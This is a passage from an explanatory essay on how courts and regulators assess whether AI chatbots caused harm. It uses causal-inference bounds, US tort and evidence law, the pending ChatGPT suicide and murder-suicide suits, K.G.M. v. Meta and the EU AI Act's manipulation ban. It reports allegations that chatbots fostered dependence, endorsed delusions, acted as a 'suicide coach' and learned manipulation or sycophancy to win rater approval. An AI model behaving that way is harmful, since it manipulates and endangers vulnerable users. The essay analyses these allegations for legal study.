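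The trial implies that 159 of the 1,000 patients would stop if none of them had a chatbot. The 84 non-users are among them, which leaves 75 users who would have stopped anyway. Since 90 users actually stopped, chatbots account for at least 15 of the 90:

lower bound = (0.174 − 0.159) / 0.09 = 0.17

Here 0.174 is the share of patients who stop when they choose for themselves, and 0.09 is the share who both use a chatbot and stop. The apparent probability of at least 0.60 came mostly from confounding.

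Combining trial data with data from outside the trial can also strengthen a claim. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a drug that a man took before he died. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 people given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 in the control group. The trial alone therefore puts the probability that he would have lived without the drug at 0.125 or higher. Outside the trial, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. If none of these 2,000 people had taken the drug, the trial implies that 28 would have died. The non-users already account for all 28, so both users who died would otherwise have lived, and the probability is 1. Tian and Pearl made up the numbers, but the example shows that a small average effect can hide a large effect on the people who choose an exposure.

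As Dawid and colleagues point out, this method needs no trial data on people assigned to the exposure, so researchers could use it to study chatbots without giving anyone a chatbot they suspect is harmful. They would still have to keep the control group off chatbots, and they would learn how using the chatbot compares with using none, not with using a safer model.

The result is also sensitive to small errors. In the medicine example, the lower bound would be 0.28 if 14.9 percent of the control group had stopped instead of 15.9 percent, and 0.06 if 16.9 percent had. The trial and the records must therefore cover the same kind of patients, the same period and the same definition of stopping. Cai (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'*, obtains narrower bounds by calculating them separately for groups with different characteristics and combining the results. Partial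 knowledge of which factors affect which others can narrow the bounds further, according to *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026).

### When no matching group exists

All these calculations need a group of people who resemble the individual in the ways that matter. For Nora, that would mean patients on blood pressure tablets who had recently become dizzy, had skipped doses and had told a relative they were about done. Some would need to use the same chatbot for a week, and the rest a safer one.

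Each added fact makes the group more relevant but also smaller. If the invented trial had 1,000 patients, only about 50 in each arm would have had side effects and also said they wanted to give up. The estimated effect on them would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18 either way. Adding the skipped doses and the repeat prescription that Nora ordered on Wednesday might leave nobody in the group.

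Analysts also disagree about which facts matter, and they may know different facts. Someone who has seen only Nora's chats would compare her with dizzy patients in general, while someone who has also read the text to her sister would compare her with patients who were more likely to stop anyway. Both could calculate correctly and reach different ranges. An expert who gives a probability should therefore name the comparison group and explain why Nora belongs in it.

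Evidence from the transcript and other records can then adjust the group figure. Suppose that an investigator starts with the range of 0.25 to 0.50 for patients who were nearly ready to give up. The repeat prescription suggests that Nora still meant to continue. The investigator might judge that such an order is three times as likely from someone who would have kept taking the tablets without the chatbot as from someone who would have stopped anyway. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by three:

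- 0.25 is odds of 1 to 3, which become 1 to 1, or 0.50.
- 0.50 is odds of 1 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 0.75.

The factor of three is a judgement that no study can check directly. The investigator should show how the answer changes with other values, and should drop the adjustment if the order turns out to have been automatic. The investigator should also avoid counting the same fact twice by using it both to choose the comparison group and to adjust the odds.

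No trial comes close to providing a group of people comparable to someone who died after months of conversations with an AI system. Observational studies might provide a relative risk, but confounding and deaths that the conversations prevented could both distort it. Without a credible control rate for people like the one who died, group data leave the probability that the conversations caused the death anywhere between 0 and 1, so the case depends on the individual evidence. Even good data may give only a range, and Dawid and colleagues sympathize with a judge who must decide on the balance of probabilities when the best available answer is "between 0.4 and 0.8".

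## What courts require as proof of causation

In an American civil case, the plaintiff must meet the more-probable-than-not standard with evidence that the judge allows the jury to hear. None of the main chatbot suits had reached a verdict by early December 2026, so the closest guide is a case about Instagram and YouTube that a Los Angeles jury decided in March.

### But-for cause and substantial factors

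The usual starting point is the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's wrongful conduct. Y(0) is then the outcome without that conduct, so the plaintiff can't choose any comparator she likes. Suppose Nora has a stroke after stopping her tablets and sues the chatbot's maker. Offering a chatbot isn't wrongful, so showing that she would have kept taking the tablets without one isn't enough. If she claims the design was defective because the chatbot didn't refer medication questions to a pharmacist, she has to show what she would have done with a version that did. If she claims the company should have warned her, the comparator is the same chatbot with a warning. Under either claim, the company would cite her decision to ignore her sister's advice to ring the doctor as evidence that she would have ignored the referral or warning too.

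Complaints tend to define causation more loosely than this. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports on a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The complaint says the deaths would not have occurred "but for" his "relationship" with the chatbot, so the comparison is with a world in which he had no such relationship. To win on a design defect claim, his estate also needs evidence about what he would have done with a ChatGPT that didn't endorse his delusions.

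Some plaintiffs have to prove two counterfactuals. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led him to delay medical care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung's arteries. He has to show that sound advice would have sent him to a doctor sooner, and that earlier treatment would have prevented the injury. If the first is 70 percent likely, and the second is 70 percent likely given the first, the chance that both are true is 49 percent, just short of what he needs. He can testify about what he would have done, but jurors may discount this because he has money at stake.

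California juries usually have to decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Under the state's standard instruction, this means that a reasonable person would think the conduct contributed to the harm, and that its role was more than remote or trivial. It needn't be the only cause, so a plaintiff doesn't lose merely because illness or a family quarrel also contributed. But the instruction normally includes the but-for test, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

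The main exception to the but-for test is for two causes that were each sufficient alone. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, neither is a but-for cause, yet courts treat both as causes. The situation is similar when someone receives the same dangerous advice from a chatbot and a web forum on the same day and would have followed either.

### When a later decision breaks the chain

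Even a but-for cause can be too remote for liability. Courts generally limit liability to the kinds of harm a defendant could reasonably have foreseen, and they ask whether someone's later decision broke the causal chain between the conduct and the harm.

Courts traditionally held that suicide broke the chain of causation because they regarded it as the person's own voluntary act. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court set out two exceptions. A defendant who intended to cause serious mental distress can be liable for a suicide that results. A defendant who was only careless can be liable if the carelessness produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide, but not if the person understood the act and could control it. Under this rule, the person's state of mind in the last days is part of the proof of causation, so the tone and coherence of the final messages matter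 as well as their content.

Many courts now ask whether the risk of the later act is what made the conduct careless. A company that should have had a safeguard against encouraging self-harm can't easily argue that self-harm was an unforeseeable result of leaving the safeguard out. The same reasoning applies to crimes by other people.

Two older California cases concerned deaths allegedly caused by words. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The state's supreme court upheld the station's liability because the station could have foreseen that listeners would drive recklessly. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), an appeals court rejected a claim by the parents of a young man who died by suicide after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's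 records. The court held that free-speech law protected the records and that the death was not foreseeable.

Unlike a record, a chatbot reply is generated for one person, who may have just mentioned suicidal thoughts. That makes harm easier to foresee, though the company can argue that no employee saw the message.

In the best-known American case about messages and suicide, a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter in 2017 over the death of her boyfriend. The judge found that her boyfriend had abandoned his suicide attempt and that she had then told him to resume it. This finding drew on a message she later sent to a friend. Such a reversal is unusually good evidence of causation because it shows what the person was doing just before the words that allegedly changed his mind. Few chat logs are likely to contain evidence this clear.

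### How judges screen expert evidence

Jurors hear an expert's opinion on causation only if the judge admits it. In federal courts, Rule 702 requires the opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider whether anyone can test the method, whether it has been peer-reviewed, how often it gives wrong answers, and whether other scientists accept it. Since December 2023, Rule 702 has stated explicitly that the side offering the expert must show that the opinion more likely than not meets the rule's requirements.

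The federal appeals court that covers California applied the rule strictly in *Engilis v. Monsanto* (2025). It upheld the exclusion of testimony from a doctor who blamed a man's lymphoma on the weedkiller Roundup without reliably ruling out obesity as a cause. An expert who blames a chatbot for a suicide in federal court should expect to be asked whether they reliably ruled out depression.

Judges can also consult the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which is advisory and now in its fourth edition. The epidemiology guide in the third edition suggests asking whether a study found an association, whether bias, confounding or chance could explain it, and then how plausible a causal explanation is. Most surveys of chatbot users would be weak evidence of causation by these criteria.

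California's state courts follow *Sargon v. University of Southern California* (2012) when deciding whether to admit expert testimony. A judge should exclude an opinion that is speculative, relies on unsuitable material or doesn't follow from the material it relies on. But the judge should keep out only opinions that are clearly invalid and unreliable, and shouldn't choose between competing experts. *Social Media Cases* (2025), a Los Angeles Superior Court ruling by Judge Carolyn Kuhl, explains how this standard applies to claims that a technology harms its users.

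Kuhl relied on a 2024 appeal, *Garner v. BNSF Railway*, about a railway worker who was exposed to diesel exhaust and died of non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. The trial judge had excluded the family's experts because no study directly linked diesel exhaust to the disease. The appeals court reversed, reasoning that the first victims of a new hazard shouldn't lose the chance to have their case heard because the research is unfinished. One of the experts estimated that the exposure caused between 2,864 and 3,875 extra cancers per million people. About 2 percent of Americans develop non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, so even if every extra cancer were of that type, the risk would rise by only about a fifth. The court therefore didn't require a doubled risk before a jury could hear the expert's opinion.

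The companies preferred to cite *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), in which an expert relied on a single randomized trial to argue that a diabetes drug causes heart failure. The trial had measured several outcomes, and its researchers warned that the increase in hospital admissions for heart failure might be a false positive. The expert admitted that the increase could have been due to chance, and he left out observational studies that found no such link. The appeals court upheld the decision to exclude his testimony.

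Randomization alone isn't enough for a judge to admit an expert's testimony. An expert who used only the petition experiments to argue that chatbots can cause patients to stop their medicines would be relying on a better trial than the *Onglyza* expert did, but the conclusion would go much further beyond what was tested.

### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

Kuhl's ruling prepared the way for the first social media addiction case to reach an American jury. The plaintiff, a young woman known in court by her initials, K.G.M., said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her and caused depression and anxiety. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers blamed design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay.

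The companies argued that the plaintiffs' experts couldn't separate the effects of design from those of content. Kara Bagot, a psychiatrist, conceded that she couldn't name a study in which people saw the same posts through different features. Kuhl still admitted Bagot's opinion on causation, explaining that a general-causation expert doesn't have to show that the product is the only possible cause of the harm.

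Kuhl also reasoned that studies finding harm regardless of content tend to suggest that the design is responsible. This inference is weak because a study that compares heavy and light users without recording what they watched can't show whether the scrolling or the videos did the harm. Neither may be the cause if teenagers use social media more because they are unhappy.

Kuhl also let Bagot rely on surveys taken at one point in time as part of a larger body of evidence, although Bagot agreed that no single survey of this kind could establish causation. Another expert, Gary Goldfield, had omitted one of his own earlier studies and a National Academies report that found too little evidence of harm across the population. Kuhl said that these omissions did not justify excluding him.

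*Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2025) reports that Kuhl allowed ten of the plaintiffs' experts to testify. However, Goldfield couldn't testify about what the companies knew, and Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety engineer, could say that certain features encourage excessive use but not that they cause mental illness.

The companies objected that Goldfield had analysed many mental health problems together. Kuhl rejected that argument, but a federal court might accept it. In a federal case about the painkiller acetaminophen, a judge excluded experts partly because they had combined autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and other conditions in one analysis. Kuhl distinguished that case because its plaintiffs claimed only two specific disorders, while the plaintiffs before her claimed a wide range of emotional harm. Experts in chatbot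 cases also risk exclusion if they combine psychosis, loneliness and suicide, or several versions of ChatGPT, in one analysis.

In November 2025 the Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) let K.G.M.'s claim against Meta go to a jury. Judge Kuhl found that K.G.M. had offered evidence that features drawing users into compulsive viewing were a substantial factor in her harm. She also rejected a "but-for" test for immunity under Section 230, so a platform isn't immune merely because the harm would not have occurred without other people's posts. That ruling doesn't remove the but-for question from negligence.

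On 25 March 2026, jurors answered "yes" to every question about Meta on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026). They found that the company had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram and that this negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M. They separately found that its failure to warn adequately was a substantial factor. The form had no question about which feature did the harm, how much of it the company caused, or what K.G.M. would have done with a safer app. The verdict is a finding about one person, and it can't serve as a scientific estimate of how infinite scroll affects teenagers.

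The jury awarded $6 million, with Meta to pay 70 percent and Google, YouTube's owner, 30 percent, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. After the trial, Meta argued that other users' messages, likes and photos caused the addiction, rather than its own design, according to the law firm Hollingsworth LLP. Judge Kuhl refused in June to set the verdict aside. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026) quotes her finding that the evidence was "sufficient to support" the jury's conclusion about Instagram. Under that standard, a verdict stands if a reasonable jury could have reached it, even if a different verdict would also have been reasonable.

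Both companies said they would appeal. The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* predicts that they will argue the causal inferences were too weak and also rely on Section 230. A jury verdict doesn't bind other courts, but an appeals court's ruling on this evidence could affect chatbot cases throughout California. In the separate federal litigation, school districts argue in *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025) that they don't have to rule out every other possible cause to get past Section 230.

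People who sue a chatbot's maker have an advantage over K.G.M. because the maker's own model wrote the words, so the maker can't blame them on another user. Researchers can also vary a chatbot's behavior while holding the topic constant, as Kirk and colleagues did with warmth. This is close to the experiment Bagot couldn't find.

### The chatbot cases

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that negligence and wrongful-death claims will probably depend on causation. The pending suits support this prediction, but judges have so far mostly decided where and when the cases should proceed.

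The largest group of suits is in San Francisco. In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court approved coordinating twelve suits as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, or JCCP 5431 (*Order Re*, 2026). In July, the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

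The plaintiffs who asked for coordination allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT in ways that made users psychologically dependent on it. They point to its memory of intimate details, its humanlike manner, its tendency to agree, the ways it prolongs conversations and its constant availability. They also assert in their memorandum that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users". This is a claim of general causation, which no court has found in these cases. Hospital records and chat logs make it plausible that chatbots worsen some people's delusions, but they are much weaker evidence that chatbots cause psychosis in people who were previously well.

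The first of these suits concerned Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. His parents allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and became his "suicide coach" (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI answered that his misuse of the product caused his actions (Kang, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, 2025). In its filing, OpenAI also said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

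Both accounts could be partly true. Earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have died without the chatbot, but many people have such thoughts for years and survive. Messages recommending help show that a safeguard existed, but whether it worked depends partly on what else ChatGPT wrote around them. A court will need the full record and evidence about how similar teenagers fare, rather than a count of good or bad replies.

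In another of the San Francisco suits, the family of Mathias Habib alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius. The full transcript can show whether it did. If so, that would help rebut a claim that he brought those ideas to the chat himself, but it wouldn't show that the ideas led to his death.

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, while the families call it a product. If the families are right, they can bring strict liability claims, which don't require proof that the company was careless. They would still have to prove that a defect caused the harm.

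*Lyons v. OpenAI*, a federal case over a murder-suicide, shows why causation needs to be analyzed separately for each death. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate sued in federal court, and hers sued in state court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April to pause the federal case. According to Courthouse News, he reasoned that deciding whether ChatGPT encouraged violence towards others in a way that caused her death wouldn't necessarily settle whether it encouraged self-harm in a way that caused his. He made no finding on either question.

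The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT helped the accused plan it. According to PBS, she says OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone that police might need to investigate. The accused has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI denies wrongdoing, and Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn.

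Her suit raises two but-for questions. If the fault was answering his questions, she has to show that the attack would not have happened without those answers, which is difficult if he could easily have found the information elsewhere. If the fault was failing to raise an alarm, she has to show that someone would have acted on one in time to stop him. A chat log could help with the first by showing whether the answers changed his plans. The second depends mainly on how police respond to such reports.

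The suits against Character.AI won't establish what courts require as proof of causation. In the first, Megan Garcia blamed the site for the death of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025, which means only that her allegations would be enough if she could prove them. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others. Companies may settle to avoid the cost of a trial, bad publicity or the risk of losing, so the settlements aren't evidence that the chatbot caused the deaths.

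Litigation can produce evidence that researchers rarely get. In a suit by a woman who says her ex-boyfriend used ChatGPT to plan threats, a judge ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers copies of his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Plaintiffs can also ask for records of internal experiments, including any that compared safer and riskier versions of a model.

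### AB 316 and the European presumptions

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore couldn't argue that ChatGPT chose its own words. The law expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The plaintiff still has to prove what would have happened with a safer chatbot.

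The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies place on the market after that date. It treats software as a product and counts medically recognized psychological harm as damage. Claimants still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive gives them two ways to obtain a presumption of causation:

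- If the claimant has proved that the product was defective, the court must presume the causal link when the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after the company has disclosed its evidence, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that what is presumed is likely.

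The company can rebut either presumption. Under a separate rule, the court can presume a defect, but not causation, if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to.

Suppose Nora lives in Germany and has her stroke after using a chatbot covered by the directive. If she proves that the missing pharmacist referral was a defect, she can argue that a stroke after stopping blood pressure tablets is the kind of harm such a defect would typically cause. The company would then have to show that she would have stopped anyway, perhaps with the text telling her sister she was "about done". Under California law, she would have to prove that she would have kept taking the tablets without the chatbot, and the same text would weaken her case.

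Courts will have to decide what "typically consistent" means for conversations. Suicide has many causes, so a claimant may struggle to show that it is a typical result of using an overly agreeable chatbot, but could more easily show this for a chatbot that encourages self-harm. Under the directive's preamble, information is not a product, so companies may argue that a chatbot's advice is just information. Claimants will reply that the defect is in the software that generated it.

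### How each method would fare

In the table, admissibility means whether a judge would probably let jurors hear the evidence, and weight means how much it should influence them. The table's assessments are judgements about American courts, because no court has yet ruled on most of these methods in a chatbot case.

| Evidence | Admissibility | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial of one conversation | Good for acts like those it measured; doubtful as the only basis for a claim about serious harm | High for petitions and small donations, low for suicide |
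| Randomized trial over weeks | Good for whatever the researchers assigned; weaker for links with hours of use | Moderate for feelings, low for most acts |
| Experiment inside the product | Good, if the logs are complete | High on whether a safer version would have reduced harm |
| Panel or natural experiment | Good in California as part of a larger body of research; less certain in federal court | Low to moderate, depending on confounding |
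| Transcript | Good once a witness or certificate shows that it's genuine | High on who wrote what and when, low on the counterfactual |
| Psychological autopsy | Uncertain | Moderate on illness, low on motive |
| Probability of causation | Good only if the study group resembles the person | High if the whole range is above or below one half |

Experiments that companies run inside their products deserve more attention, because they compare the same chatbot with and without a safeguard, which can be the same comparison a court makes. But a company that never measured what users did outside the chat would have little to disclose.

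A transcript faces few obstacles to admission. Federal rules let a qualified person certify a copy of electronic data by matching its cryptographic hash, so no witness has to testify just to authenticate it. Lawyers can usually also use a dead person's messages to show that person's state of mind or intentions. Getting an expert's interpretation of the transcript admitted will be harder. A careful federal judge might let jurors read the messages but exclude an expert's opinion that they "drove" someone to act, if the expert reached it just by reading them and can't describe a method or its error rate. An expert who reports that blinded coders found a certain kind of reply in 40 messages can describe both.

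Courts have sometimes accepted stronger claims about causation than the science supports. In *Jackson v. State* (1989), a Florida appeals court upheld the admission of a psychiatrist's testimony, based on a psychological autopsy, that a mother's abuse was a substantial contributing cause of her daughter's suicide. Nobody had validated the method for that purpose. A judge who admits such testimony about a chatbot should at least require the expert to explain which other causes they considered and what evidence would have changed their mind.

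## What regulators require before they act

Regulators can often act once they have evidence that a product is likely to cause harm, because they mostly try to protect people they will never identify. A court hearing a claim for damages has to decide whether a chatbot harmed one particular person. A regulator deciding whether to require a safeguard can use an experiment showing that the safeguard sends more users to a doctor or pharmacist, even if the experiment doesn't show which users were influenced.

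### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions. The fine can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain what an authority must prove. One requirement is that someone marketed the system, put it into service or used it, which is true of any public chatbot. The technique, the distorted behaviour, the decision and the harm are harder to prove.

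**Technique.** The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Under the guidelines, manipulation can count as purposeful even if no human intends it. A model may learn to manipulate from its training data, or because doing so wins approval from the people who rate its replies. The guidelines exempt incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions. They may also exempt false statements that a model accidentally makes up, provided that the provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health.

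A complaint about Nora's chatbot might well fail on this element. The chatbot agreed too readily that her tablet was to blame and never mentioned a pharmacist, but poor advice isn't necessarily a manipulative technique. The complaint would be stronger if the company's records showed that training had rewarded the model for agreeing with users regardless of the facts.

**Distorted behaviour.** The technique must materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The original proposal covered only systems intended to do this, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, so good intentions are a weaker defence under the final law. A change in behaviour isn't enough, because lawful persuasion changes behaviour too. The petition experiments found a large effect on signing but didn't test whether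 people had become less able to judge the issue. The experiment with sponsored books comes closer to showing impairment, since most readers didn't notice that the chatbot was steering them, but an unwanted e-book is unlikely to count as a significant harm.

Read literally, the requirement that a technique led a person to make a decision they would not otherwise have made involves a claim about Y(0), the decision they would have made without the technique. The European Commission reads it more loosely. It asks for a "plausible causal link" between the technique, the behaviour and the harm, and does not require the effects to have fully materialised. An authority can rely on scientific knowledge and on information about how the system affects people in real life.

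The guidelines are not binding. A company facing a large fine could point out that the Act applies the word "likely" to the harm but not to the decision, and that the guidelines call for a narrow interpretation of the bans because the fines are so high. The Commission's reading still seems better, because the ban covers systems whose objective is to distort behaviour, which would make little sense if the attempt had to succeed first. The EU's Court of Justice has the final say. It may also have to decide how strong a "plausible" link must be, because the guidelines treat the word as interchangeable with "reasonably likely", which sounds more demanding.

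**Significant harm** can be physical, psychological or financial, and need only be reasonably likely. In one of the Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot encourages users to exercise excessively without rest or water. The ban applies if the provider could reasonably expect some users to follow this advice and suffer serious harm, such as a heart attack, and took no suitable precautions.

The guidelines exclude harm from outside factors that the provider can neither control nor reasonably foresee, such as depression caused by events in a user's private life. Authorities should apply this exclusion sparingly, because a company with millions of users can foresee that some of them are depressed, even if it can't tell which ones.

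A related ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or social and economic circumstances. It doesn't require proof that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision, which makes it easier to apply to a chatbot that exploits children. Loneliness alone doesn't qualify as a vulnerability under this ban, but a system that exploits lonely people may fall under Article 5(1)(a).

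### Why the average consumer is a poor guide

The European Commission borrows its approach to distorted behaviour from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an EU consumer law. Under that directive, an authority only has to show that a misleading advertisement was likely to affect the decision of an average consumer, meaning someone reasonably well informed, observant and careful. It doesn't have to prove that the advertisement changed anyone's purchase, or that a certain percentage of people would be misled. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions.

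The average-consumer test works well for an advertisement because everyone sees the same words. In a chatbot conversation, each person's messages shape the replies, so there is no single text for the average consumer to read. The people a chatbot influences most may also be far from average.

In the earlier invented trial, 60 percent of patients with side effects stopped their tablets with the general-purpose chatbot, compared with 24 percent with the safer one. Among other patients, 6 percent stopped with the general-purpose chatbot and 12 percent with the safer one. If only one patient in ten had side effects, 114 of every 1,000 patients would stop with the general-purpose chatbot and 132 with the safer one. The general-purpose chatbot would then look better overall, which would hide the harm to patients with side effects.

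The guidelines let an authority get round this problem by considering the average member of a targeted group or, if that doesn't work, a specific individual. The Future of Privacy Forum also notes that the average consumer may be of little help when a system personalises its messages. But a general-purpose chatbot answers dizzy patients without targeting them, so a company could dispute whether they are a targeted group. If the authority considers an individual like Nora instead, it faces the familiar difficulty of judging how she would have decided without the technique, although it only has to show that the system was capable of undermining her choice.

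Regulators would do better to judge the system as a whole than any one message, using an experiment that randomly assigns people to different versions of the chatbot. They should ask for separate results for groups defined before the experiment begins, such as teenagers or people who mention a symptom.

### Reporting a serious incident

The AI Act's reporting rules require even less proof, because a report only starts an investigation. Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI used in hiring and credit scoring. They must report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. Under the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page, a provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The deadlines run from the day it becomes aware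 of the incident:

- 15 days in most cases
- 10 days for a death, with a report due as soon as the provider suspects a causal link
- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a widespread infringement of EU law

The provider can file an incomplete report first, which is sensible because nobody could code a long transcript, interview a family and test rival explanations in ten days. A bigger weakness is that the ten days start only when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so a company that never looks for links between its conversations and later deaths will have little to report.

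The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published for comment in September 2025, defines causation with a version of the but-for test. An incident or malfunction is a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred, or probably would not have occurred, without it. The test therefore compares the faulty system with the same system without the fault, rather than with no AI at all. The phrase "in its concrete form" probably also covers a harm that would otherwise have happened later.

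The draft allows causation to be indirect, even when a person's decision comes between the AI output and the harm. In one example, an AI system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on that reading and chooses the wrong treatment, and the patient suffers. All four of the draft's examples involve a professional or an organisation acting on AI output about someone else, rather than a user following advice given to them. The draft also excludes incidents that result from unexpected errors by users. A provider might describe Nora's decision to stop without asking her doctor as such an error, but it is easy to foresee that people will act on answers about their medicines.

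A stroke that put her in hospital would meet the draft's definition of serious harm to health, though stopping the tablets would not itself be a serious incident. If Article 73 covered her chatbot, the provider would then have to consider whether a malfunction had probably contributed to the stroke.

To preserve evidence, Article 73 also bars a provider, during its investigation, from altering the system without first telling the authorities if the change could affect later evaluation of the causes. The draft mentions software updates and modified log files as possible alterations. A chatbot company should fix a dangerous fault quickly, but it should first save the old model and its settings and inform the authorities.

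Most chatbots won't fall under Article 73, because general-purpose and companion chatbots are not normally classed as high-risk, though a system built to influence how people vote would be. Article 55(1)(c) is more relevant to a product like ChatGPT. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The draft guidance doesn't cover this duty, so its definition of causation may not apply. Providers can instead consult a voluntary code of practice, which also lists harmful manipulation among the risks they should assess.

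### What applies after the 2026 changes

In July 2026 the EU changed the timetable through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The table follows the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*.

| Rule | Applies from | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and exploiting vulnerability, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | 2 February 2025 | In force |
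| Incident reports for general-purpose models with systemic risk, Article 55(1)(c) | 2 August 2025 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Incident reports for high-risk systems, Article 73 | 2 August 2026 | Formally in force, but of little practical effect yet |
| High-risk rules for listed uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Postponed |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Postponed |

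The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk but not the Article 73 duty to report serious incidents. Until the classification rules apply, it is hard to see who would have to report. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) says the final guidance was expected to apply from 2 August 2026, the original date for most of the high-risk rules.

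The Omnibus also changed who enforces the Act. With some exceptions, the AI Office alone now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. National authorities generally remain responsible for a companion app that runs on another company's model.

The AI Office can act on a complaint, inspect a company's premises, and order the company to provide access to its system, explain how it works, and keep any data and documents needed to assess compliance. These powers could matter more to the study of causation than the ban itself, because the AI Office could require a company to preserve its experiment logs, retired models and assignment probabilities, which outside researchers rarely see. But it can use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so a bereaved family can't expect to receive that information.

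### Deception in the United States

American regulators have no equivalent of Article 5. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the state attorneys general rely mainly on older laws against deceptive and unfair business practices.

In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General (2026) sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The complaint cites Florida's test for deception, which covers a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment. The FTC's test is similar but also requires the statement, omission or practice to be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers do about the product, such as whether they buy or use it.

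This causal claim differs from those in private lawsuits over a death or injury because the exposure is what the company said about its chatbot, and the behaviour is the decision to use or trust it. If a company advertised its chatbot as a reliable source of advice on medicines when it knew otherwise, an attorney general would only have to prove that the advertisement was likely to mislead a reasonable patient into relying on the chatbot, not that the chatbot caused Nora to stop her tablets.

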